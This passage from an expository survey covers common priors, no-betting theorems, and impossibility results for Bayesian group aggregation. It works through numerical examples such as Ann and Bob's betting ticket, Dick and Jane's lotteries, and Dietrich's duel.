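One can also give the assumption a meaning without any earlier stage, by looking at the bets people would accept now. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, used an example of Gul's to show how. Ann knows whether it is raining. Bob does not, and his probability for rain is either 0.4 or 0.5. Ann doesn't know which and considers the two equally likely, whatever the weather. All this is common knowledge. Now consider a ticket with these payoffs:

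| | Bob's probability is 0.4 | Bob's probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 22 |
| No rain | 20 | 2 |

If it is raining, Ann values the ticket at the average of 0 and 22, which is 11. If it is dry, she values it at the average of 20 and 2, also 11. If Bob's probability is 0.4, he values the ticket at 0.6 × 20 = 12. If it is 0.5, he values it at the average of 22 and 2, also 12. So it is common knowledge that Ann values the ticket at 11 and Bob at 12. If she sells it to him for 11.5, each expects to gain 0.5 in every state.

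No common prior could produce these beliefs. Ann's beliefs require the two cells in each row to have equal prior probability. Bob's require the two cells on the right to have equal probability, and the two on the left to have probabilities in a ratio of 2 to 3. But if the right-hand cells are equal, Ann's beliefs make the left-hand cells equal too, which contradicts Bob's. The ticket reveals this conflict, but Aumann's theorem does not, because there is no uncertain event for which Ann's and Bob's probabilities are both common knowledge.

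The economist Stephen Morris proved in 1994 that, for finite models in general, a common prior exists exactly when no bet makes it common knowledge that everyone expects to gain, whatever their private information. Yossi Feinberg independently proved a version for a wider class of models. A bet here is any set of payments among the members that adds up to zero in every state. One direction of the proof is easy, because under a common prior the members' expected gains must also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

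Samet (1998) gave a short geometric proof of the other direction in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*. A distribution over four states is a point in a tetrahedron, where each corner represents certainty about one state. In the example, Ann has two possible beliefs, one for rain and one for dry weather, and each is a point. Any prior that yields these beliefs after conditioning is a weighted average of the two, so her possible priors form the line segment between the points. Bob's form another segment. A common prior would be a point on both segments, but the segments do not meet. When two closed convex sets in the tetrahedron do not meet, a plane separates them, with one set strictly on each side. The plane's equation assigns a number to each state, and those numbers are the payoffs of the bet. In the example, they are the ticket's payoffs minus its price of 11.5, and their expectation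 is negative everywhere on Ann's segment and positive everywhere on Bob's. Samet extended the argument to any number of people.

In *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, Samet (1996) gave another test that uses only present beliefs. The test uses sequences such as Ann's expectation of some quantity, Bob's expectation of Ann's expectation, Ann's expectation of that, and so on. If everyone gives positive probability to each state they consider possible, and nothing narrower than the whole set of states is common knowledge, a common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, the sequence converges to the same number whoever comes first. For the ticket, the sequence stays at 11 if it starts with Ann and at 12 if it starts with Bob.

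These results answer Gul's question about meaning, but people can still be rational without a common prior. In the umbrella story, Ann can sell Bob a ticket for 0.6 that pays 1 if it rains. Both expect to gain 0.3, and both have coherent beliefs. One would expect such trades among people with different priors. Imprecise beliefs can make people less willing to bet. If Ann and Bob both follow Bewley's rule and their credal sets overlap, no bet between them is strictly better than abstaining for both, because their expected gains add up to zero under any distribution in the overlap.

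### Where priors come from

If Ann and Bob have different priors, something must have caused the difference. Aaronson suggests tracing it back through friends and teachers to a time before the first influence, when the two still had the same prior. Their later differences would then come from conditioning on different experiences. Aaronson credits Tyler Cowen and Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?* with following this reasoning to the point where only a difference in DNA might remain. This raises the question of how much confidence Ann should have in an opinion if, with other genes, she would have had the opposite one.

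Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turned this question into a theorem. In standard models everyone's prior is common knowledge, so nobody can be uncertain about how they came to have it. Hanson therefore gave each agent a "pre-prior", a distribution over both the events in the world and the priors that nature might have handed out. The pre-prior *q*ᵢ of agent *i* has to satisfy a condition called pre-rationality:

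*q*ᵢ(*E* | *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) = *p*ᵢ(*E*).

In words, an agent who started from the pre-prior and learned which priors everyone had received would arrive at its actual prior. The condition links the beliefs of one agent only, and different agents may have different pre-priors.

It follows that once Ann has taken her own prior into account, she can learn nothing more about rain from Bob's, but she must treat her own as highly informative. Suppose she thinks nature was equally likely to give her a prior of 0.3 and Bob 0.9, or the other way round. Pre-rationality requires her to give rain a probability of 0.3 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so her pre-prior for rain is 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she received the higher number is then 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75 if it is going to rain, but only 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.125 if it is not. Ann must therefore believe that whatever gave her a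 prior was correlated with the weather. If Bob is pre-rational and considers the same two possibilities, he must instead believe that he was the one likely to get the higher number if it was going to rain.

The usual accounts of where people's attitudes come from don't support such beliefs. Hanson considers a hypothetical gene for optimism. Under Mendel's rules, a brother and sister have the same chance of inheriting it, and neither is more likely to get it in situations that call for optimism. If Ann accepts that her prior and Bob's could have been swapped in this way, with the swap no more likely in wet weather than in dry, then pre-rationality requires the two priors for rain to be equal. Hanson argues that cultural transmission offers little more support for such beliefs, since there is little reason to think some children are much better than others at copying the most accurate attitudes.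 Any advantage from better information belongs in what they condition on, not in their priors.

Hanson's argument is stronger than an appeal to modesty because it derives common priors from consistency within each person's beliefs, together with enough agreement about where the priors came from. It still depends on accepting pre-rationality. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum post, describes this condition as treating the details of one's own creation like an update, and the argument as worth careful thought but not clearly right. An obvious doubt is that no agent ever held the pre-prior. Gul's complaint about a stage that nobody was ever in applies at least as much to a stage before it. But some facts about origins do seem to matter. In an example Hanson takes from the philosopher William Talbott, someone is convinced that fleas sing and then learns that an experimenter altered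 their brain to produce odd beliefs. It would be strange for them to remain just as convinced.

Even someone who accepts the condition may not know how to satisfy it. Ann could give up her 0.3 probability of rain, or her belief that the genetic lottery was independent of the weather. If she keeps that belief, she and Bob need a common prior for rain, but the condition does not determine whether it should be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

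## The impossibility theorems, 1979 to 1998

If Ann and Bob have different tastes and no argument brings them to a common prior, neither Harsanyi's theorem nor a pooling function is enough by itself. Using both would mean averaging their probabilities with one rule, combining their utilities with another, and maximising expected utility with the results. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that almost no choice of rules makes this work.

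Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed that the group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on their utilities. They also required the group to adopt any probabilities on which all members agree, and never to choose an act if every member prefers another available one. Under these requirements, the rule for combining beliefs must be dictatorial, meaning it copies one particular member's probabilities whatever the others believe.

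Keeping beliefs and utilities apart restricts the group a good deal. A group probability of 0.6 for rain satisfies the Pareto condition when Ann and Bob have the same tastes. If the group uses 0.6 in that case, a rule that ignores tastes requires it to use 0.6 when their tastes differ too. Ten years later, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed that it does not help to let the group's probability depend on tastes, for example by moving it towards Ann's when she has more at stake in the weather.

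### Dick and Jane

*On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989) is about two agents, Dick and Jane. Dick gives an event *E* a probability *P* of 0.1, and Jane gives it 0.3. Suppose there are three prizes: nothing, silver and gold. Both agents rank nothing worst, with utility 0, and gold best, with utility 1, but the utility *U* of silver is 0.1 for Dick and 0.4 for Jane.

The acts in this example pay out in lottery tickets, so an act might give a 20 percent chance of silver if *E* happens. Everyone agrees on the chances printed on the tickets, and only *E* is in dispute. For some pairs of acts *f* and *g*, the expected utility of *f* minus that of *g* is

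(*P* − 0.2)(*U* − 0.25) − 0.015 + *e*,

where *e* is a small positive number. With *e* = 0.005, these two acts fit the formula:

| | If *E* happens | If *E* does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | 80% chance of silver | 4% chance of gold |
| *g* | 21% chance of gold | 20% chance of silver |

For Dick, *f* is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.044, and *g* is worth 0.1 × 0.21 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.039. The same calculation for Jane gives 0.124 and 0.119. Each of them prefers *f* by 0.005, which is *e*. An agent with the average of their probabilities and the average of their utilities prefers *g*:

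| | Probability of *E* | Utility of silver | Value of *f* | Value of *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Average of the two | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.072 | 0.082 |
| Dick's probability, Jane's utility | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Jane's probability, Dick's utility | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.077 |

Dick and Jane like *f* for opposite reasons. Dick thinks *E* will probably not happen and cares little for silver, so he likes the chance of gold that *f* gives if *E* does not happen. Jane thinks *E* is more likely than Dick does and likes silver, so she likes the large chance of silver that *f* gives if *E* happens. Pivato and Tchouante recount that Mongin later traced the whole difficulty to agreements of this kind, which he called spurious unanimity.

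### Why no other compromise works

No average will solve Dick and Jane's problem. With one event and three prizes, the expected utility of any act is a constant plus multiples of *P*, *U* and the product *PU*, so these three numbers describe everything about an agent that matters here. They are (0.1, 0.1, 0.01) for Dick and (0.3, 0.4, 0.12) for Jane.

Dick's three numbers and Jane's three numbers can be plotted as two points in space. If the group's point is not on the line segment between them, a plane separates it from the segment, as in Samet's proof about bets. The plane's coefficients describe two acts that Dick and Jane both rank one way and the group ranks the other way. That violates the weak Pareto condition, so the group's three numbers must be a weighted average of Dick's and Jane's.

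The second constraint on a Bayesian group is that its third number must be the product of the first two. Halfway along the segment, the third number is the average of 0.01 and 0.12, which is 0.065, but the product of the first two is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The gap is the 0.015 in the formula. If Jane has weight *w* and Dick 1 − *w*, the gap is 0.06 × *w*(1 − *w*), which is zero only when one of them has all the weight.

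The general theorem covers any two Bayesian agents with different probabilities and different tastes, as long as they agree that some prize is better than some other. If the group must also be Bayesian, with utilities that do not depend on the state, the weak Pareto condition forces it to copy either Dick's beliefs and utilities or Jane's. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish call these the autocratic solutions.

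The strong Pareto condition rules out even an autocrat. Suppose Jane is the autocrat, and the group must choose between a 30 percent chance of gold and a ticket that pays gold if *E* happens. Jane is indifferent, but Dick values the 30 percent chance at 0.3 and the ticket at 0.1. Strong Pareto therefore requires the group to prefer the 30 percent chance, while a group with Jane's preferences is indifferent. If Dick is the autocrat, the same problem arises with a 10 percent chance of gold, because he is indifferent between that and the ticket while Jane prefers the ticket.

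The theorem holds Dick's and Jane's probabilities and utilities fixed, so no compromise exists even if the group chooses its probability with full knowledge of their utilities. But the conflict shrinks as Dick and Jane get closer to agreement, because the gap is proportional to the difference in *P* times the difference in *U*. If they differed by only 0.01 in each, the averaged agent could overrule them only where their expected gains averaged less than 0.00005, which a group might reasonably accept.

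### Two pairs instead of one agent

The positive half of the theorem is that the preferences Dick and Jane share are transitive and satisfy independence, though they are incomplete. For example, Dick and Jane have no shared preference between a ticket that pays gold if *E* happens and a 20 percent chance of gold, since Dick values the ticket at 0.1 and Jane at 0.3.

Two probability–utility pairs, (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), can represent these incomplete preferences. On this representation, *f* is better than *g* when it has the higher expected utility under both pairs. Ann and Bob had the same tastes, so they could add every probability between theirs without losing a shared preference. Dick and Jane can't do the same, because once the averaged agent is added, the three no longer agree that *f* is better than *g*. By the theorem, every pair of a probability and a state-independent utility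 other than these two conflicts with some preference that Dick and Jane share.

Bewley preferences can't describe such a group either, because they have a single utility function. In 1995 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane published axioms for a broader class of incomplete preferences, which they represented by sets of probability–utility pairs. An agent with such preferences is imprecise about its tastes as well as its beliefs.

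### Levi's rule for groups

Isaac Levi had already proposed a way of choosing with imprecise beliefs and tastes. Under Levi's rule, an option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility for some permissible probability distribution and some permissible utility function. Any permissible distribution can be paired with any permissible utility function, and both sets are convex. For Dick and Jane, this means any probability from 0.1 to 0.3 can be paired with any utility from 0.1 to 0.4.

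The rule breaks the Pareto condition. In a choice between *f* and *g*, the averaged agent prefers *g*, so *g* is E-admissible and the group may choose it, although Dick and Jane both prefer *f*. Removing the averages from the two sets would not fix this, because an agent with Dick's probability and Jane's utility prefers *g* by 0.025, and so does an agent with Jane's probability and Dick's utility. Neither agent is a member of the group, but the rule includes both because it combines every probability in one set with every utility in the other. Dick and Jane agree on *f* only because each evaluates it with their own probability and their own utility.

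If we apply Levi's test only to the two real pairs, *g* is inadmissible, because *f* is best for both Dick and Jane.

Averages can mislead even a group with shared tastes once there are more than two options. Seidenfeld (2012), in *Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups*, describes two medical experts who must choose a treatment for a patient who may have an allergy. The first expert gives the allergy a probability of 0.4, and the second gives it 0.6. They also disagree about the weather in China, where the first gives some condition a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.8. Both are sure that the weather has nothing to do with the patient. Their options are worth:

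| | First expert | Second expert | Equal linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as not allergic | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treat as allergic | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pay 0.01 to learn the weather in China, then let it decide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would choose the third plan, but the linear pool ranks it first. Pooling creates a correlation between the allergy and the weather, as it did between the coin and the rain in Bill and Sue's case. The Pareto condition does not exclude the plan, because it compares options two at a time and there is no single alternative that both experts prefer. Levi's test excludes the plan if the group's set of distributions contains only the two experts' own, but not if it also contains their average.

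Seidenfeld concludes that a team should reject every option that all its members find unacceptable, and that its set of distributions should be the union of theirs. The convex hull, which adds weighted averages of the members' distributions, preserves their unanimous preferences between two acts, but choices among three or more can depend on whether those averages are in the set.

### Mongin's theorems

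Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish's result is about two people. Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) proved impossibility theorems for any number of members in Savage's framework, where acts have no given probabilities. His *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* (1998) derived the counterparts for finitely many states with lottery tickets as outcomes, the setting of Dick and Jane. Both papers take one fixed list of members and their preferences, so they too do not rely on Hylland and Zeckhauser's separation.

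With three or more members, it is not enough that they all differ. Mongin uses two conditions to express how they must differ:

- **Independent probabilities:** no member's distribution is a weighted sum of the others' distributions, even with negative weights.
- **Independent utilities:** no member's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' utility functions plus a constant. Equivalently, for each member there are two lotteries that this member ranks and that leave everyone else indifferent.

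If the group and all its members are Bayesian agents with state-independent utilities, the results are as follows.

| | Independent probabilities | Independent utilities | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | the group has one member's utilities | the group has one member's probabilities | the group copies one member entirely |
| Strong Pareto | possible only if the members' utilities are the same apart from scale and sign | possible only if all the members have the same probabilities | impossible |

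Pareto indifference alone gives much the same results as weak Pareto, except that the group's utilities may also be the exact reverse of some member's. The two exceptions, shared tastes and shared probabilities, still appear in the first two columns.

The argument for independent utilities takes only a few lines of algebra. Pareto indifference again makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the members', with weights *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. Choose some outcome and set its utility at zero for everybody. Then take an act that gives outcome *x* in state *s* and the zero outcome in every other state. Writing *p*₀ and *u*₀ for the group's probability and utility, we get

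*p*₀(*s*) · *u*₀(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ · *p*ᵢ(*s*) · *u*ᵢ(*x*).

An act that gives *x* in every state yields *u*₀(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ · *u*ᵢ(*x*). Putting this into the first equation and moving everything to one side leaves

Σ *a*ᵢ · [*p*₀(*s*) − *p*ᵢ(*s*)] · *u*ᵢ(*x*) = 0.

This holds for every outcome *x*, and the utilities are independent, so each coefficient *a*ᵢ · [*p*₀(*s*) − *p*ᵢ(*s*)] must be zero. Anyone with a non-zero weight therefore has the same probabilities as the group. If no two members have the same probabilities, only one can have a non-zero weight, and the group gets both its probabilities and its utilities from that member.

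Without the independence conditions, real compromises may exist. Suppose two more people join Dick and Jane, one with Dick's probability and Jane's utility, and the other with Jane's probability and Dick's utility. The four products *PU* are 0.01, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.03. Their average is 0.05, which equals the average probability, 0.2, times the average utility, 0.25. The averaged agent's expected utility for any act is the average of the four members' expected utilities, so this agent satisfies even the strong Pareto condition. It still prefers *g*, but so do the two new members.

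How much the theorems rule out thus depends on the group. A small group that faces many states and outcomes will normally satisfy both conditions, since only a coincidence would make one person's probabilities an exact weighted sum of the others'. But there can't be more independent distributions than there are states, so a group with more members than states always violates the first condition. For such a group, the theorems neither rule out a compromise nor guarantee one. Mongin describes the conditions for three or more people as more technical and harder to interpret than the requirement that two people differ.

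### The weighted sum and state-dependent utility

Dick and Jane can rank every pair of acts and respect all their shared preferences if they each calculate every act's expected utility from their own probability and utility, then add the results with positive weights. Whenever both prefer one act to another, its weighted sum is also higher. With weights of one half, *f* is worth (0.044 + 0.124)/2 = 0.084 and *g* is worth (0.039 + 0.119)/2 = 0.079, so the group chooses *f*. Conversely, Mongin proved that a group whose preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and the strong Pareto condition must rank acts by such a sum, provided the members agree on at least one strict preference.

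What such a group lacks is a utility function that is the same in every state. Its ranking depends on four numbers:

- Gold if *E* happens contributes ½ × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.2.
- Silver if *E* happens contributes ½ × (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.065.
- Gold without *E* contributes ½ × (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.8.
- Silver without *E* contributes ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.185.

Each contribution should be a probability times a utility. If the group's probability for *E* is 0.2, gold has a utility of 1 in both cases. Silver then has a utility of 0.325 if *E* happens and about 0.231 if it doesn't. Silver itself is no more useful in one case than in the other. But Jane gave *E* three times the probability that Dick did, so her liking for silver has three times the weight of his indifference to it if *E* happens. (Andrew Critch's later theorem about an AI that serves people with different beliefs is about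 this kind of shift in weight.)

In ordinary life, utilities often depend on the state. Mongin mentions the standard example of an agent whose states include their own death, and there are many less dramatic ones in insurance. So one could accept state-dependent utilities for groups and say that Dick and Jane form a Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.2.

The difficulty is that 0.2 is only one of many priors that fit. Choose any other probability for *E* strictly between 0 and 1, divide the four contributions by the new probabilities, and the result is a different list of utilities with exactly the same preferences:

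| Prior for *E* | Gold if *E* | Silver if *E* | Gold without *E* | Silver without *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.325 | 1 | 0.231 |
| 0.26 | 0.769 | 0.25 | 1.081 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 1.6 | 0.37 |

The group would make the same choices under each of these rows. The prior is 0.2 if we assume gold is equally valuable in both cases, and 0.26 if we assume silver is. By the 1989 theorem, no prior lets gold and silver each have the same value in both cases. Mongin writes that without some restriction on the possible probabilities, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

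This matters if one wants to know what the group believes about *E*, which can't be inferred from its preferences. It doesn't matter if one only wants the group to act decisively on everything its members agree on, since the weighted sum achieves that. Pivato and Tchouante mention two more recent approaches by the economist Yves Sprumont that also keep the Pareto condition at full strength. They describe the drawback as a loss of collective rationality, because the group's decisions no longer maximise subjective expected utility.

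### Pinning down the prior

In 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a way to identify the probabilities of an agent whose utilities depend on the state. The questioner asks for the agent's actual preferences and for what it would prefer if its probabilities were some given distribution. Because the questioner supplies the probabilities in the second case, they can infer from the answers how much the agent values each prize in each state. They can then use these values and the agent's actual preferences to infer its own probabilities.

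In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane used a version of this method to test whether allowing state-dependent utilities avoids the impossibility. They found that dropping the axiom of state-independence allows a continuum of compromises, but an agent's preferences then do little to determine its probabilities and utilities. Once the method makes the probabilities identifiable, two Bayesian agents again have no Bayesian compromise that satisfies a weak Pareto rule, except under very restrictive conditions.

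The example of Dick and Jane shows where the conflict comes from. If both imagine that *E* has a probability of 0.5, they have the same probabilities. If the group must respect their unanimous preferences in this imagined case too, Harsanyi's theorem applies. The group's utility for silver relative to gold is then a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.4, and it is the same whether or not *E* happens. But the group's actual preferences require 0.325 if *E* happens and 0.231 if it doesn't. Other weights change these figures but don't make them equal unless one person's weight is zero.

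Mongin's 1998 paper extended this analysis to larger groups and found that the impossibility returns only in some parts of the problem. He imagines two people on holiday, one adventurous and one quiet. In good weather, the adventurous one prefers rock climbing to canoeing but is indifferent between picnicking and swimming, while the quiet one has a preference between picnicking and swimming but is indifferent between climbing and canoeing. In bad weather, both are indifferent among all four. Their utilities are independent only in good weather, so the theorem forces the group to copy one person's relative probabilities only among the good-weather states. A group might have to adopt one member's probabilities for some events and another's utilities for others, with no clear pattern elsewhere.

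These results are only as convincing as the imagined preferences they rely on. Mongin concedes that an agent might see no sense in stating what it would prefer if it had somebody else's probabilities. Anyone who shares this doubt has less reason to accept that the impossibility returns, and is left with a weighted sum whose prior is partly set by convention.

### Which requirement to give up

Mongin expressed a "highly qualified" preference for weakening the Pareto condition and keeping the group Bayesian. He also noted that a 1990 paper by Levi appeared to sketch restrictions on that condition. Mongin's main example is an insurer who asks a panel of experts which version of a new policy to sell. The insurer is also an individual making a decision, so it seems natural to hold the insurer to the same standard of rationality as the experts.

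An insurer who can find out the experts' probabilities and utilities can combine each separately, though Hylland and Zeckhauser had shown that this plan conflicts with Pareto. The insurer then still follows the experts when they agree about utilities in each state, but not always when they agree about which act is better. An insurer who took simple averages of Dick's and Jane's numbers would choose *g*, against the advice of both. Mongin defends this by arguing that people may have the last word on their own values but nobody has it on questions of fact, and that a preference between uncertain acts mixes the two. He admits that even a value judgement, such as that a hole in the ozone layer is bad, can depend on scientific facts. His defence also assumes that the observer is not one of the experts. If Dick and Jane are themselves the committee, they would have to accept a decision that both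 consider a mistake.

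## Spurious unanimity and weaker Pareto conditions, 1997 to 2024

Mongin at first favored weakening the Pareto condition only with qualifications, but he later attacked the condition directly. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997 and published almost twenty years later, Mongin (2015) argued that a group need not follow a shared preference if its members hold it for opposed reasons.

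Mongin imagined a poor country with an old way of life, whose people could have a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour at no cost to themselves. Some of them want the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many people and products that the old ways will disappear. The others treasure the old ways and want the bridge because they expect only a little extra traffic and convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thought this gave an outside funder no reason to build it. A funder needs a reason to endorse a preference, and the preference alone isn't enough, since people may have formed it without considering the consequences. A funder who adds no views of their own can use only the people's reasons, and here those contradict each other. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the funder would have to work out which side is right, and the unanimous vote doesn't help with that.

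*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a more recent example, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Both camps therefore vote to adopt a two-thirds rule.

Such cases are common. Mongin showed that in Savage's framework, any two people with different probabilities who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways have infinitely many spurious agreements. For example, suppose Dick prefers a 25 percent chance of gold to silver, and Jane prefers silver. Let *F* be the event that *E* does not happen and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of success comes up. Dick gives *F* a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and Jane gives it 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Both prefer "the chance of gold if *F* happens, silver otherwise" to the reverse, Dick because he thinks *F* more likely than not and Jane because she thinks it less likely.

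Mongin applied the argument even where nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old ways and make the poor better off. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both support the bridge because each thinks its gain outweighs its loss. Mongin considered this agreement spurious too. This view has serious consequences, because Harsanyi's theorem and the usual case for trade both rely on unanimity among people with opposed tastes. Most later work objects to unanimity only when beliefs conflict.

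### The duel and the return of one prior

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, made the case with two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which means death. If *p* is the probability that the first gentleman wins, his expected utility from the duel is 6*p* − 5 and his opponent's is 1 − 6*p*. He wants to fight only if *p* is above 5/6, and his opponent only if *p* is below 1/6, so they would never both want to fight if they agreed on *p*. But each gives himself an 85 percent chance of winning, which makes his expected utility 0.1, so both choose to fight.

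No single probability would make both of them want to fight, because the two values add up to −4 whatever *p* is. The standard Pareto condition still requires the group to prefer the duel.

Gilboa and colleagues proposed a Pareto condition restricted to acts whose outcomes have probabilities that all members agree on. If every member is indifferent between two such acts, the group must be indifferent too. They proved that in Savage's framework, a Bayesian group satisfies this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions (plus a constant) and its probability distribution is a weighted sum of the members' distributions. The two sets of weights can differ, and ruling out negative weights requires slightly stronger conditions.

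The weighted sum of utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. More surprisingly, the condition also determines how the group forms its beliefs, even though it doesn't cover events that the members disagree about. If every member gives an event a probability of one half, they are all indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent as well, so it also gives the event a probability of one half.

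Now suppose that every member gives events *A* and *B* a probability of 0.3 each, but the group gives *A* a higher probability than *B*. Savage's states can be divided so finely that some event has, for every member and for the group, a probability halfway between those of *A* and not-*B*. Each member gives this event (0.3 + 0.7)/2, or one half, but the group gives it more, which contradicts the previous step. The same argument works when the members' probabilities differ, as long as each member gives *A* and *B* the same probability. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for it, and further algebra shows that it is a weighted sum of them.

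Dick and Jane can now form a Bayesian agent with one sharp prior. With equal weights, it is the averaged agent, which chooses *g* although both prefer *f*. The restricted condition allows this because the values of *f* and *g* depend on *E*, and Dick and Jane disagree about its probability. Gilboa and colleagues point out that Raiffa discussed experts in this position in 1968 and thought the decision should follow the averages rather than the experts' unanimous advice.

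### No-betting Pareto

The restricted condition discards a great deal of harmless agreement. If Ann and Bob give rain different probabilities, it has nothing to offer on any plan that depends on the weather, even one that both would support under either probability. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a filter that keeps more. An act *f* dominates *g* in their sense if

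- everyone whose utility differs between the two acts in at least one state prefers *f* by their own beliefs, and
- there is at least one probability distribution under which all of those people would have a higher expected utility from *f*.

Nobody has to hold that distribution. It only has to exist.

Suppose Bob pays Ann 50, and she agrees to pay him 100 if it rains. Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.3, so she expects to gain 20. Bob thinks it is 0.9, so if he has nothing else at stake and cares only about his expected winnings, he expects to gain 40. But under any shared probability, one person's expected gain is the other's loss, so this contract fails the test. Gilboa and colleagues prove that any such contract fails when people start with the same wealth in every state, aren't fond of risk and only move money among themselves.

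The same contract passes if Bob runs a market stall that earns 100 on dry days and nothing when it rains. With the contract he has 50 either way. Suppose he is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of his money. His utility is then about 7.1 with the contract, and his expected utility without it is 10 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of rain. He gains if *p* is above about 0.29, and Ann gains if it is below 0.5. Any value in between would justify the deal for both, so it counts as insurance and not as a bet, even though they disagree about the weather as much as before.

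Neither the duel nor Dick and Jane's agreement on *f* passes the test. With Dick's utility for silver, *f* is better only if the probability of *E* is below about 0.13, and with Jane's, only if it is above about 0.27.

Gilboa and colleagues also showed how to run the test without searching for a probability distribution. A suitable one exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people involved, some state gives them a higher weighted average utility under *f* than under *g*. If the duellists have equal weights, their average is −2 whoever wins, compared with 0 for no duel, so the duel fails the test. This version needs the people's utilities but not their beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that a regulator could ask two pension funds to name one belief under which both would gain from a trade.

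The test has a loophole, because the duel passes if we add a state in which it brings both gentlemen eternal bliss, even if both are certain that this state won't occur. Both would prefer the duel under a distribution that makes the state likely enough. The economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoid this by considering only distributions in the convex hull of the members' own. Gilboa and colleagues chose not to impose this restriction. They argue that when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and all of them may be, even about what they agree on. They accept that their version requires care in choosing the states.

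No-betting Pareto evaluates unanimous preferences one at a time and provides no ranking in other cases. A committee that adopts it still needs a prior, or some other way to decide, when its members disagree.

### Groups that must also learn

The averaged agent of 2004 has a weakness shared by every linear pool. Updating before pooling usually gives a different answer from updating afterwards. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asked which groups can both maximise expected utility and update on shared information by Bayes' rule.

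Dietrich's illustration is another duel, with three possible states. The first gentleman gives 0.85 to being the stronger fighter, 0.05 to his opponent being stronger and 0.1 to his opponent having a better weapon. The opponent gives these states 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7. The first gentleman's utilities are the same as before, but this opponent is reckless and assigns 0 to losing. With averaged utilities, the group assigns 0.5 to a win for the first gentleman, −2 to a win for the second and 0 to no duel. Then both learn that there is no better weapon. The value of the duel to the group is:

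| | Before the news | After the news, updating the pool | After the news, pooling updated opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | −0.75 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Geometric pool | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A group with a linear pool would plan to fight if this news arrived, and then refuse when it did.

Dietrich's theorem is about rules that turn any list of members' preferences into group preferences. Suppose there are at least three states and the members always agree that some particular state is possible. If their tastes stay fixed, a rule satisfies the following conditions exactly when it combines utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by a geometric pool:

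- **Dynamic rationality:** when everyone learns the same event, the group's new preferences are its old ones conditioned on that event.
- **Minimal Pareto:** if all the members have the same probability distribution and are all indifferent between two acts, so is the group.
- **Continuity:** small changes in the members' preferences never make the group's jump.

The group is again a Bayesian with a sharp prior, but that prior differs from the linear average. The weights can depend on the members' tastes but not on their beliefs.

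Minimal Pareto is much weaker than the restricted condition, and it has to be, because geometric pooling can violate the restricted condition. Rodrigo and Stefan both gave dry weather a probability of 0.5, so they are indifferent between a ticket that pays if it is dry and one that pays if it rains. The restricted condition requires the group to be indifferent too, but their geometric pool makes dry weather slightly more likely than rain, so the group prefers the first ticket. Minimal Pareto doesn't apply here, because the two men disagree about heavy and light rain. Dietrich conjectures that a group that satisfies dynamic rationality and the restricted condition has to copy one member's beliefs.

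Another, independent reason to want the weaker condition is that people can agree on a probability because of conflicting beliefs. In Dietrich's example, everyone thinks that Brexit harms the British economy. Some think so because they believe the government's advisers predicted harm and they trust the advisers, while others believe the advisers denied it and were wrong.

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, disputes dynamic rationality itself because, much as in Elkin and Pettigrew's case of the two racegoers, news can discredit an expert who thought it unlikely, and someone who hears only the updated opinions can't tell that this has happened. Yang shows that the rule can be a linear pool if pooling before and after the news must give the same result only when the experts agreed beforehand about every state the news rules out.

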